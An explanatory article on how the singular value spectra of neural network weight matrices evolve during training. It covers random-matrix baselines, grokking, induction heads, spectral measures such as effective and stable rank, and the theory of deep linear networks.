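# How the singular values of neural network weights change during training

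## Weight matrices, singular values and training

A neural network computes its output by passing a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a table of numbers called its weight matrix, usually adds a constant to each result, and then applies a simple nonlinear function, such as setting negative values to zero. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the network performs its task. Most of what the network has learned is therefore stored in its weight matrices, but a single entry in a matrix with hundreds of rows and columns means very little by itself. The singular value decomposition rewrites the whole matrix as a set of directions, each with a strength, and researchers use it to follow how networks change during training.

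Part of the interest in singular values is practical. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Such work usually starts from what the network computes on inputs that researchers have chosen. A data-free signal, which is computed from the weights alone, would not depend on that choice. It might show that a network had begun to generalize, or had formed a particular mechanism, before anyone thought to test for it.

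### Input directions, output directions and gains

A matrix W with n rows and m columns turns a list of m numbers into a list of n numbers. It helps to picture each list as an arrow. The singular value decomposition writes the matrix as

W = U diag(σ₁, σ₂, …) Vᵀ

where the columns of V are input directions at right angles to one another, the columns of U are output directions at right angles to one another, and the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 are gains. An arrow along the i-th input direction comes out along the i-th output direction, σᵢ times as long. Every other input is a mixture of the input directions, and the matrix handles each part of the mixture separately.

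For example, the matrix W with rows (1, −1) and (2, 2) outputs the difference of its two inputs and twice their sum. We can find its singular value decomposition by hand from WᵀW, which has rows (5, 3) and (3, 5). WᵀW stretches the arrow (1, 1) by a factor of 8 and the arrow (1, −1) by a factor of 2 without turning either. These two arrows are the input directions of W, and the square roots of 8 and 2, about 2.83 and 1.41, are its singular values. As a check, W maps the length-one arrows (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) to (0, 2.83) and (1.41, 0), whose lengths are the two singular values.

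The decomposition also splits W into a sum of simpler matrices, one for each singular value. Here the larger singular value contributes the rows (0, 0) and (2, 2), and the smaller contributes (1, −1) and (0, 0). Dropping the smaller piece leaves the best approximation to W that uses a single direction, which is why people compress a matrix by keeping its top singular vectors and discarding the rest. The squared entries of W add up to 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10, and so do the squared singular values, 8 + 2.

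If training changes the second row to (4, 4), the larger gain doubles to 5.66, while the smaller gain and the singular directions stay the same. Effective rank, a measure of how evenly a matrix spreads its gains, falls. If training instead swaps the two rows of the original matrix, both singular values stay the same, but the matrix now sends each input direction to the other's output. Changes of this kind don't show up in the singular value spectrum, which is the list of singular values, so one has to follow the singular vectors to see them.

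### The spectrum of an untrained matrix

A random matrix has a spectrum too, and a very regular one. When the entries are independent with mean zero and standard deviation s, and the matrix is large with n rows and m ≤ n columns, the singular values fill a continuous band, the bulk, between two sharp edges:

s√n (1 − √(m/n)) and s√n (1 + √(m/n))

The singular values of a large random matrix with independent entries fall mostly within a band, where they follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. For a 512-by-128 matrix whose entries have variance 1/512, the band runs from 0.5 to 1.5. For an n-by-n matrix whose entries have variance 1/n, it runs from 0 to 2.

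So an untrained matrix already stretches some directions three times as much as others, or far more if it is square, and unequal gains in a trained network can't be interpreted without comparing them with this random baseline. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, made this comparison for a 512-by-512 matrix in a network that classifies small photographs. Before training, the spectrum matched the law for random matrices with no adjustable parameter. After training, most singular values still followed a slightly modified version of the law, but a few lay beyond its edge. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats such departures as very strong evidence of non-random structure in the weights.

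Deviations from random matrix theory indicate that a network has learned something, but their absence does not show that it has learned nothing. Thamm and colleagues give the example of a network trained to imitate another network of the same architecture whose weights are random. A perfect imitator would have learned everything there was to learn, yet its weights would not deviate from the predictions of random matrix theory.

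### How training changes the weights

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that grows with the network's errors. Gradient descent computes how much the loss would change with a small change in each weight (the gradient), then moves each weight a short step in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the step. AdamW, a widely used refinement, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, so that weights with small gradients still move at a reasonable pace.

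AdamW also applies weight decay, which shrinks all weights by a small fraction at every training step. With learning rate η, decay coefficient λ and gradient-based step G, the rule is

W ← (1 − ηλ) W − ηG

In its textbook form, weight decay adds a penalty to the loss equal to λ times the sum of the squared weights. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) rewrites that sum as the sum of the squared singular values, as in the worked example. By itself, the shrinking step multiplies every singular value by the same factor and leaves the singular directions unchanged, so the spectrum keeps its shape. Weight decay can reshape the spectrum only together with the gradient, which rebuilds the weights along some directions and lets them shrink along others.

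How much the initial random weights' contribution fades depends heavily on the training settings. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained a small transformer with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay coefficient of 1.0, so decay removed 0.1% of every weight at each step. At that rate, the initial weights' contribution halves about every 700 steps and is almost gone after the full 25,000. They also trained a simpler network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer, using a coefficient of 0.01. In the MLP, about 37% of the initial contribution would remain even after 100,000 steps. One would therefore expect a random bulk left over from initialization in the MLP but not in the transformer.

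To study these changes after training, researchers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at chosen steps. If two events happen between consecutive checkpoints, researchers can't tell from the checkpoints which came first.

### Grokking on modular addition

The standard small test case is addition modulo a prime. The network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and 96 and must output the remainder of a + b after division by 97. For example, 50 and 60 give 13. Mehendale and Chopra trained their transformer on 30% of the 9,409 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. A network that had only memorized its training pairs would fail this test.

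All of their transformers fitted the training pairs within 250 steps. Test accuracy stayed low for thousands more steps and then climbed steeply, passing 95% between step 6,500 and step 21,000, depending on the random starting weights. Generalization that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data is called grokking, and the grokking onset is the first step at which test accuracy passes a stated threshold, here 95%. Yunis credits Power and colleagues with introducing the phenomenon in 2022.

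Grokking is useful for studying spectra because memorization and generalization happen at different times, and because researchers know what the finished network computes. Addition modulo 97 is equivalent to adding angles on a dial with 97 marks. The trained networks represent a and b through cosines of such angles and combine them into the cosine of the sum. Nanda and colleagues worked this out in 2023, and according to Yunis, the final weight matrices alone are enough to recover it. So at least someone who knows what to look for can find a network's mechanism in its final weights.

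The spectrum is a much coarser summary, and comparing it with the random edge at initialization can make growth in the weights look like structure. The MLP's first-layer matrix is 128 by 194 and starts with entries of variance one, which puts the random edge at about 25. Mehendale and Chopra report a largest singular value of 111 at step 20,000, over four times that edge. But the weights as a whole had grown about 4.6-fold by then, and a random matrix with entries of that size would have its edge near 116. The largest singular value was therefore still no larger than chance would produce, even though the MLP had passed 95% test accuracy around step 12,600 and was answering every test pair correctly by step 20,000. By step 100,000, the largest singular value had reached 203, past a rescaled edge of about 167.

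### Attention heads and the induction circuit

Modular addition is a toy task. The second mechanism for which the moment of formation is well documented occurs in transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each position, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. Attention heads move information between positions.

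Each head has four weight matrices, and they act in two pairs. The query and key matrices decide where the head looks. Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, writes the score that position i gives to position j as

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ M xⱼ, with M = W_qᵀ W_k

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the two positions' vectors. M is the QK matrix. The head converts the scores into weights and attends most to the positions that score highest. The value and output matrices multiply together into the OV matrix, which sets what the head copies from those positions into the current one. The products matter more than their factors, because many different pairs W_q and W_k yield the same M and hence the same behaviour.

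A QK matrix needs its own random baseline. In the small transformer above, each head works in 32 dimensions while the residual stream has 128, so its QK matrix is 128 by 128 but has at most 32 nonzero singular values. An untrained QK matrix is also far from symmetric. Some heads have to treat "j comes before i" differently from "i comes before j", and one can measure this by the size of the antisymmetric part of M (the part that changes sign when i and j are swapped) relative to M as a whole. Li shows that random query and key matrices give a value of about 0.71, so a head that scores 0.7 might seem strongly directional even if it has learned nothing.

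The induction circuit joins two heads in different layers. Suppose a text contains the name "Marta Okafor" and, some lines later, "Marta" again. The circuit predicts "Okafor", in these steps:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at the position of "Okafor" attends to the token just before it and writes into the residual stream the information that "Marta" came before.
2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "Marta" looks for a position that carries this information. Its QK matrix matches the current token against what the previous-token head wrote, and it attends to "Okafor".
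3. The induction head's OV matrix copies "Okafor" into the prediction.

This is the match-and-copy operation that Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) describe in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*. Both matching and copying matter. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports a search for training examples that promote induction heads, which worked less well when the score covered only the matching pattern than when it covered the whole head. A signature confined to the QK matrix could miss the copying.

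The connection between the two heads can be detected in the trained weights. In GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, Li took three known induction heads and ranked all earlier heads by how far their OV output overlapped with the induction head's QK matrix. The known previous-token head came first each time, out of 60 or 72 candidates. The induction circuit forms abruptly during training. Singh and colleagues found that the accuracy of small two-layer transformers stayed at about 50% and then jumped to nearly 100% as induction heads appeared. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a similar phase change in language models and proposes that the new heads account for much of the models' ability to learn from examples in their input.

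### Cause, early sign and the evidence for each

Grokking and the formation of the induction circuit each happen at an identifiable point in training, so we can ask whether changes in the singular values cause the new behaviour or only accompany it, and whether an observer can detect those changes in the weights before the behaviour appears. The two questions can have different answers, because a by-product of slow preparation could be an excellent early sign without causing anything, and a change that does cause the behaviour could come only a few steps before it, too late to give useful warning.

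For networks without nonlinear functions, theorists have derived equations in which large singular values grow faster than small ones, provided that the weight matrices of adjacent layers satisfy a matching condition at the start of training. Yunis found that ordinary image, speech and language networks do not satisfy this condition, but their large singular values still grew faster than the small ones. The theory may still identify the right process, but its proof does not cover these networks.

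Observing checkpoints establishes the order of events. A spectral change that comes after a behaviour cannot have caused it, but a change that comes before is harder to interpret because a third factor, such as weight decay, may drive both. Mehendale and Chopra state that timing without intervention cannot show cause. Timing can show whether a change is an early sign of the behaviour, but only if networks that never acquire the behaviour are also examined. Mehendale and Chopra tracked how periodic the MLP's hidden units became, a natural candidate for an early sign given the cosine solution. The measure rose before the onset of grokking, but it also rose in every network that never grokked, so it cannot be used to predict grokking.

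Interventions give the best evidence about cause, because the experimenter changes one thing during training and observes what follows. For this reason, Singh and colleagues hold chosen internal activations fixed throughout training, and they contrast this method with correlational studies of checkpoints. However, an intervention can easily change more than intended. The usual way to cap a matrix's rank is to write it as a product of two thinner matrices, and Mehendale and Chopra found that this factorization changes when grokking begins even if the rank is not capped. Without a full-rank control that used the same factorization, they would have concluded that low rank speeds up grokking. A cap that delays grokking is also somewhat ambiguous. The delay is evidence against the idea that low rank causes generalization, but the cap may have blocked a route that training needed for other reasons.

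Such interventions require retraining networks from scratch many times. This takes little compute for a small network learning modular addition but a great deal for a large language model, so the causal evidence comes mostly from small networks. Most of what researchers know about spectra in large networks comes from public checkpoints.

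## Measures of spectral change between checkpoints

Each layer of GPT-2 small has several thousand singular values, which change from one checkpoint to the next. To track these changes, researchers summarize each matrix's spectrum in one or two numbers and plot them against the training step. The choice of measure affects the conclusions, because the same change can appear at different training steps under two reasonable measures.

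### How evenly a matrix spreads its gains

Effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli proposed in 2007, treats the singular values as shares of a total and measures how even the shares are:

pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

effective rank = exp(H)

H is the entropy of the shares. If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is exactly k. Stable rank compares all the squared singular values with the largest:

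stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

A direction's energy is its squared singular value, and stable rank is the total energy divided by the energy of the top direction. *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training* (2026) interprets stable rank as roughly the number of patterns that share the weight. *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio* (2026) reports a stable rank of about 15 to 20 for the output matrix of language models with 3 billion parameters, so the top direction holds 5 to 7% of that matrix's energy. The top-k share is the fraction of energy in the k strongest directions, and a related measure is the number of directions needed to reach 99% of the energy. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) tracks the spectral gap, which is the relative separation of the first two singular values, for instance (σ₁ − σ₂)/σ₁.

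Suppose a matrix has four singular values and we save checkpoints at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000. In the first interval, the largest value grows from 1 to 4, and in the second, the two smallest each shrink from 1 to 0.1.

| Measure | Step 1,000: (1, 1, 1, 1) | Step 2,000: (4, 1, 1, 1) | Step 3,000: (4, 1, 0.1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 4 | 3.17 | 1.96 |
| Stable rank | 4 | 1.19 | 1.06 |
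| Top-1 share of energy | 25% | 84% | 94% |
| Top-2 share of energy | 50% | 89% | 99.9% |
| Directions holding 99% of energy | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Gap, (σ₁ − σ₂)/σ₁ | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

At step 2,000, for example, the shares are 4/7, 1/7, 1/7 and 1/7. Their entropy is 1.15, which gives an effective rank of 3.17, while the stable rank is 19/16.

About 96% of the fall in stable rank happens in the first interval, but 59% of the fall in effective rank happens in the second. Once the top singular value is 4, each of the three weak directions, with singular value 1, adds only 1/16 to the stable rank, so losing two of them barely changes it. Effective rank uses unsquared singular values, and the weak directions still make up 3/7 of their sum. Stable rank therefore mostly shows when the strongest direction grew, while effective rank also responds to the fading of the others.

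The date assigned to a spectral change also depends on the rule used to choose it. Mehendale and Chopra use both the step at which effective rank falls most steeply and the first step at which it drops below 99% of its running maximum. In the example, the steepest-fall rule places the change in a different interval for each of the two measures, while the 99% rule places it in the first interval for both.

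Stable rank and effective rank can disagree much more in a big matrix. With one singular value of 20 and 99 singular values of 1, the stable rank is 1.25 and the effective rank is 72. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) chose effective rank because it predicted how far the matrices could be compressed and stable rank did not. Stable rank never exceeds effective rank, as *ER-LoRA* (2025) notes.

Papers also use the name "effective rank" for different quantities. *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights* (Yunis, Patel and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the entropy H itself, which goes from 1.39 to 1.15 to 0.67 in the example. To compare layers, the paper then divides H by the matrix's rank R. A perfectly flat spectrum then scores ln(R)/R, which is 0.038 for R = 128 but only 0.009 for R = 768, so a wide layer looks more compressed than a narrow one even if both spectra are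 flat. This problem doesn't affect comparisons of a single matrix over time.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, square the singular values before computing each one's share of the total. In the example, their version gives 4, 1.84 and 1.26, and most of the fall comes in the first interval, as it does for stable rank. They also report the entropy divided by its maximum, which ranges from 0 to 1, and the ratio of the 75th to the 25th percentile of the squared singular values, which a single extreme value hardly affects. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) applies the unsquared formula to a network's activations, so its measure is not data-free, because computing activations requires running inputs through the network.

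Averages over a whole network also need care, because papers weight the matrices differently. *Spectral Weight Decay* weights each matrix by its smaller dimension, whereas *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) weights it by its number of parameters.

None of the measures in the table depend on the overall size of the weights, so doubling every singular value doesn't change them. *Beyond Perplexity* also tracks threshold rank, the number of singular values above a fixed cutoff. Threshold rank can fall merely because weight decay shrinks the whole matrix.

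The power-law exponent α describes the tail of the spectrum. One fits it by assuming that the density of large squared singular values λ falls off as λ^(−α). A smaller α means a heavier tail. The number of values above 2λ is half the number above λ when α = 2, but only an eighth when α = 4. The fit requires a large matrix and a choice of where the tail begins.

### How far the directions move

None of these measures detects a change like the earlier swap of the rows (1, −1) and (2, 2). One remedy is to subtract one checkpoint from the next and examine the difference, as *Beyond Perplexity* does. For the swap, the difference has rows (1, 3) and (−1, −3), and its only nonzero singular value is 4.47.

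Yunis and colleagues follow individual directions instead. Their singular vector agreement compares step t with the final step T:

S(t)ⱼₖ = |uⱼ(t) · uₖ(T)| × |vⱼ(t) · vₖ(T)|

where u and v are output and input directions of length one, and the dot product of two such directions is the cosine of the angle between them. They plot the diagonal, which pairs the j-th direction at step t with the j-th at the end, and average its first ten entries. If an input direction and its output direction are each 30 degrees from their final positions, the agreement is 0.87 × 0.87 = 0.75. S(T) equals 1 by construction, so some rise towards the end is inevitable. It also requires the final checkpoint, so an observer can compute it only in retrospect and can't use it to predict anything during training.

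Inter-layer alignment compares the output directions of one matrix with the input directions v′ of the next, at the same step:

A(t)ⱼₖ = |uⱼ(t) · v′ₖ(t)|

Yunis and colleagues again average the first ten diagonal entries. An average of 1 means that the ten strongest output directions of one layer coincide, in order, with the ten strongest input directions of the next. But the average misses directions that match in a different order. If the strongest output direction coincides with the second-strongest input direction, and the second-strongest output direction with the strongest input direction, the first two diagonal entries are 0 and the match appears only in the full table of overlaps.

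To apply the formula to real architectures, Yunis and colleagues ignore residual connections, which let a layer read from earlier layers as well as the one just before it. In image networks, where a filter covers a small patch, they use only the centre of the next layer's filter, partly because the edges aligned less well on average. In their speech network, they use the submatrix that aligned best. The last two choices raise the reported alignment, which matters when judging whether it exceeds chance.

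A singular value decomposition determines each pair of singular vectors u and v only up to a joint change of sign, because (−u)(−v)ᵀ = uvᵀ, and software may return either version. A(t) needs its absolute value because u and v′ come from separate decompositions, so the sign of their product is arbitrary. In S(t), the arbitrary signs cancel without an absolute value. Because S(t) takes one anyway, it still indicates perfect agreement if training exactly reverses part of a matrix, from uvᵀ to −uvᵀ.

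Near-equal singular values cause more trouble. If two singular values are equal, any two perpendicular directions in the plane spanned by their singular vectors are equally valid, so the pair that the decomposition returns is arbitrary. If they are almost equal, a tiny change in the matrix can rotate the pair by a large angle. For example, changing both zeros to 0.01 in the matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 1) turns its singular directions by 32 degrees, and the agreement between old and new is 0.72. The same change to the matrix with rows (4, 0) and (0, 1) turns them by 0.2 degrees.

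The singular values in the bulk of a random matrix are closely spaced. For example, if the 128 singular values of a 512-by-128 matrix fill the band from 0.5 to 1.5, they are on average less than 0.01 apart. A small change to the matrix can rotate the corresponding singular vectors a lot, so low agreement between these vectors at two checkpoints doesn't show that the matrix has changed much. A top singular vector may stay stable partly because its singular value has moved away from the others.

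Principal angles avoid much of this problem by comparing whole subspaces, such as the spans of the top k singular directions at two checkpoints. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. The next is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. If the columns of P and Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the cosines of the angles are the singular values of PᵀQ. Rotating the basis vectors within a subspace does not change these angles. However, if the k-th and (k+1)-th singular values are nearly equal, the subspace is unstable, so it is best to choose k at a gap in the spectrum.

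### How many directions the network needs

A direction with a small singular value may still matter to the network, depending on the inputs and on what later layers do with the result. One can test this by keeping only the top k singular directions of a matrix, leaving the rest of the network unchanged and running the test inputs. Mehendale and Chopra count directions in this way by two criteria. The accuracy count is the smallest k that keeps 99% of the test accuracy. The output count is the smallest k for which

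‖f₍ₖ₎ − f‖ ≤ 0.1 ‖f‖

where f lists the network's outputs on all test inputs, f₍ₖ₎ lists the outputs after truncation, and the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squares. If the loss depends only on differences between outputs, they first subtract each input's average output. Neither count is a data-free signal, since both require test inputs.

The accuracy count has a flaw. A prediction is correct as long as the correct output is the largest, and the margin is the distance by which it leads the best wrong output. A larger margin lets the outputs move further before the prediction changes. Suppose a matrix has three directions, the network has two outputs, and every test input behaves as follows:

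| Directions kept | Early: correct output, wrong output | Late: correct output, wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.80, 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.42, 0.58 | 0.70, 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.17, 0.83 | 0.45, 0.55 |

Early in training, deleting the third direction flips the prediction, so the accuracy count is 3. Later, deleting it leaves the prediction correct, so the accuracy count is 2. Yet both times the third direction raises the correct output by 0.1 and lowers the wrong one by 0.1. Deleting it changes the outputs by 20% early and 17% late, so the output count stays at 3. The accuracy count falls only because the margin grows from 0.04 to 0.60.

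Mehendale and Chopra found this pattern in their MLP. After the onset of grokking, the accuracy count fell from about 110 to 65 of 128 directions, while the output count stayed at about 122. Judged by the accuracy count alone, the network would seem to rely on far fewer directions than before. The output count also depends on an arbitrary choice, the 10% tolerance, but growing margins alone do not lower it.

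### What counts as a low or high value

The maximum possible value of a measure is rarely the right baseline. The first-layer matrix of Mehendale and Chopra's MLP has 128 singular values, and its effective rank before training is 114.6. Its squared entries sum to about 128 × 194 = 24,832 and the random edge is at about 25.2, so its stable rank before training is about 24,832 / 25.2² ≈ 39. Anyone who expected an untrained matrix to have a stable rank of 128 would mistake this for strong compression.

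Measures of direction also have chance baselines. The average overlap between two random directions is about 0.03 in 768 dimensions, so an inter-layer alignment of 0.1 would be well above chance. Large subspaces overlap much more by chance. Any two 89-dimensional subspaces of a 128-dimensional space share at least 50 dimensions, and the mean cosine of the principal angles between two random ones is 0.773. Mehendale and Chopra measured 0.775 between the top 89 output directions of their MLP's first layer before and after training, so this overlap is not evidence that training preserved the initial subspace.

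For attention heads, Li uses a random baseline that keeps a matrix's singular values and randomizes its input and output directions. It leaves effective rank and stable rank unchanged, so it can't serve as a baseline for them. It is useful for measures of how input and output directions relate to each other, such as the relative size of a QK matrix's antisymmetric part. The square of that measure is

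½ (1 − tr(M²)/‖M‖²)

where tr(M²) is the sum of the diagonal entries of M², and ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. When the directions are random, tr(M²) is close to zero, which explains the baseline of √½ ≈ 0.71 and why it holds whatever the singular values. In GPT-2 small, 140 of the 144 heads differ from this baseline by more than two standard deviations.

Random baselines can show that training has changed the spectrum, but attributing the change to generalization also requires a comparison with networks that only memorize. Yunis and colleagues train one network on correctly labelled photographs and another on the same photographs with random labels. Mehendale and Chopra use random labels as the comparison for their MLP and runs that never grok as the comparison for their transformer.

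Such comparisons can mix several effects. Most of the transformers that never grokked had weaker weight decay, which affects the spectrum by itself. At step 5,000, before any network had generalized, 99% of the energy of one MLP input matrix lay in about 74 directions at a weight decay coefficient of 1.0, compared with 92 at 0.3 and 113 at 0.1. The cleanest comparison is therefore with the one run that had the same weight decay but never grokked, at the same training step.

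### Query and key matrices

Because many pairs of query and key matrices give the same QK matrix M = W_qᵀ W_k, the spectra of the two factors can change while the head computes exactly the same function. For any invertible matrix G of the right size, we can replace W_q with GᵀW_q and W_k with G⁻¹W_k, and the product stays the same:

(GᵀW_q)ᵀ (G⁻¹W_k) = W_qᵀ G G⁻¹ W_k = M

Suppose that W_q and W_k are both the 2-by-2 identity matrix, and let G have rows (2, 0) and (0, 0.5). The new W_q and W_k both have singular values 2 and 0.5. The stable rank of each has dropped from 2 to 1.06, but M and every attention score are unchanged. Rank compression in a query matrix alone may therefore reflect only how the query and key matrices divide the gains between them. The same argument applies to the value and output matrices, so comparisons of what a head computes should use the spectra of the QK and OV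 matrices.

The individual factors still affect training. In the example, the sum of squared weights rises from 4 to 8.5, so weight decay penalises the new pair more than the original, even though both give the same scores. The inter-layer alignment that Yunis and colleagues compute between W_q and W_k also changes under some choices of G, but not when G is a rotation.

In many language models, the product M doesn't determine every attention score. Models such as Pythia and Llama use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. This puts a rotation between W_qᵀ and W_k that disappears only when a token attends to itself. M alone determines the scores in that case, but all other scores also depend on information in the query and key matrices that M doesn't contain. G must now commute with the rotations to leave every score unchanged, which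 leaves less freedom to re-express the two matrices. For these models, Li computes a separate product for each rotation frequency.

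## Theory of linear networks: why large singular values grow first

Effective rank and similar measures show how a spectrum changes, but not why some singular values outgrow others. The best-understood explanation comes from deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights and no nonlinear functions between them. These networks are too limited for most real tasks, but theorists can exactly solve the equations that describe their training.

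### A linear function with nonlinear training

A two-layer linear network multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ and the result by a matrix W₂. This is equivalent to multiplying the input by the single matrix W = W₂W₁, so the second layer adds nothing to what the network can compute. But it changes how the network learns, because training adjusts W₁ and W₂ separately.

The smallest case has one weight in each layer, a and b, so the network multiplies its input by ab. If the correct multiplier is s, the loss is ½(s − ab)². Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, then follows

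da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

Each weight moves at a speed proportional to the other, so when both are close to zero, both barely move, however large the error. By contrast, a single weight w with loss ½(s − w)² moves fastest at the start, when the error is largest. The two-layer loss is also not convex. For s = 1, the settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have zero loss, but halfway between them, at (0, 0), the loss is ½ and the gradient is zero.

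### The solution for two layers

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the same equations for whole matrices in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. They assumed whitened inputs, meaning the input features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Training then depends on the data only through the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. The singular value decomposition of that matrix splits the task into modes, each with an input direction, an output direction and a target strength s. In a network with enough hidden units, W ends up equal to the correlation matrix, so each s is also a final singular value of W.

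If the starting weights are arbitrary, the modes interfere with one another until training has moved them into perpendicular directions of the hidden layer. Saxe and colleagues avoid this by choosing starting weights whose singular directions already match those of the data and the neighbouring layer. Each mode then has its own a and b, which follow the two equations above independently of the other modes.

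The equations keep a² − b² constant, so if a and b start equal, they stay equal. The product p = ab is a singular value of W, and it follows

dp/dt = a(db/dt) + b(da/dt) = (a² + b²)(s − p) = 2p(s − p)

The solution is an S-shaped curve:

p(t) = s e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/p₀)

where p₀ is the starting strength. One unit of time is 1/η training steps at learning rate η.

Suppose a task has two modes with target strengths 4 and 1, and both start at 0.01.

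| Time | Strong mode | Weak mode | Effective rank of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 3.53 | 0.07 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.36 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.80 | 1.57 |
| End | 4 | 1 | 1.65 |

A mode's relative growth rate is 2(s − p), which starts at about 8 for the strong mode and about 2 for the weak one. The strong mode reaches half its target at time 0.75 and the weak mode at time 2.30. The time a mode takes to grow is roughly proportional to 1/s and depends weakly on its starting strength.

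The effective rank of W falls from 2 to about 1.10 near time 0.9, then climbs back to 1.65 as the weak mode grows. It is therefore lowest when the network has learned only half of its task. The drop is smaller in a single layer than in the product W, because each layer's singular values are the square roots of those of W. The effective rank of W₁ falls from 2 to 1.44 and recovers to 1.89.

In this idealized setting, a mode's growth is visible in the weights somewhat before most of the drop in its part of the loss. Between time 0 and time 1, the weak mode grows sevenfold while its part of the loss falls by only 12%. Someone who saw only the weights could infer the target strength from the growth rate and predict when the network would learn the mode. But the equations contain only correlations in the training data, so a mode of strength 4 grows equally fast whether it comes from a genuine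 regularity or a coincidence among the training examples. The growth therefore predicts what the network will fit, but not whether it will generalize.

The formula assumes special starting weights, but it also approximated the learning curves reasonably well when Saxe and colleagues trained networks from small random weights on 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 output features. It worked reasonably well for a network with a smooth nonlinear function in its hidden layer too, though the researchers warn that this probably depends on the task. Small weights keep such a network nearly linear early in training, and the researchers don't expect the formula to stay accurate once the weights have grown.

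Later theorists have tried to extend the same mathematics to nonlinear networks. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) studies networks that set negative values to zero, mainly by calculating the training dynamics of linear modules. This approach is natural because, on any single input, such a network acts like the linear network formed by its active units.

### What depth adds

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, derived the growth equation for a product W of N weight matrices. If σ is a singular value of W with output direction u and input direction v, then

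dσ/dt = N · σ^(2 − 2/N) · g, where g = −uᵀ ∇ℓ(W) v

The factor g, the only one that involves the data, is the rate at which the loss ℓ would fall if σ alone increased. N is the same for every singular value, so it speeds them all up equally. The middle factor scales a singular value's growth by its own size.

The exponent is easiest to derive when all N layers contribute the same gain a, so that σ = aᴺ. A small change in one layer's gain changes σ by aᴺ⁻¹ times as much. The layer's gradient is therefore aᴺ⁻¹g, and following it changes σ at a rate of aᴺ⁻¹ × aᴺ⁻¹g = a²ᴺ⁻²g. Adding up the N layers gives N a²ᴺ⁻² g, which is N σ^(2 − 2/N) g. With two layers and g = s − σ, this is the equation of Saxe and colleagues.

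At depth 1 the exponent is 0, and size has no effect on growth. At depth 2 it is 1, at depth 3 it is 4/3, and it approaches 2 in very deep networks. Given the same g, a singular value of 1 therefore grows as fast as one of 0.01 at depth 1, 100 times as fast at depth 2 and about 460 times as fast at depth 3. For the task with target strengths 4 and 1, and modes that start at 0.01, the equation gives:

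| Depth | Strong mode half learned | Weak mode half learned | Weak mode's size when strong mode reaches 2 | Lowest effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 1.65, at the end |
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.30 | 0.043 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 3.77 | 0.021 | 1.04 |

A single layer learns both modes at the same time, and its effective rank never dips below the final value. With more layers, the network learns the modes at different times.

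All three networks end with singular values 4 and 1 because the data in this task determine W completely. Depth affects the final result only when many different matrices fit the data. Arora and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which the loss depends on a single number computed from W. Suppose the singular directions have stopped changing, the gradient pushes one singular value half as hard as another, and both start at 0.01. When the larger one reaches 4, the smaller one is 2.0 at depth 1, 0.20 at depth 2 and 0.055 at depth 3. At depth 3 the smaller one stays below 0.08, however large the other becomes.

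They also tested depth on matrix completion, the task of filling in a matrix from some of its entries. For random 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 or 10, networks with three or four layers recovered the missing entries much more accurately than two-layer networks when trained on few entries. With many entries, all depths did well. Low-rank solutions helped here because the true matrix had low rank, and the experiment gives no reason to expect a benefit when the true matrix doesn't have low rank.

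The equation assumes gradient flow and balancedness, the condition that each matrix times its transpose equals the next matrix's transpose times that matrix. Weights that start very close to zero satisfy it approximately. Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Data*, keep the balanced start but use gradient descent with steps of finite size. If each of L layers has gain λ in a mode with target strength 1, one step is

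λ ← λ + η λᴸ⁻¹ (1 − λᴸ)

which is the same growth law in discrete form. Their interest is in the curvature of the loss, that is, how sharply it bends in each direction of weight space. For modes of equal strength and a nearly uniform start, they prove that the nonzero curvatures split into two clusters whose ratio is about L. In their simulations with two to seven layers, the measured ratio closely matched L.

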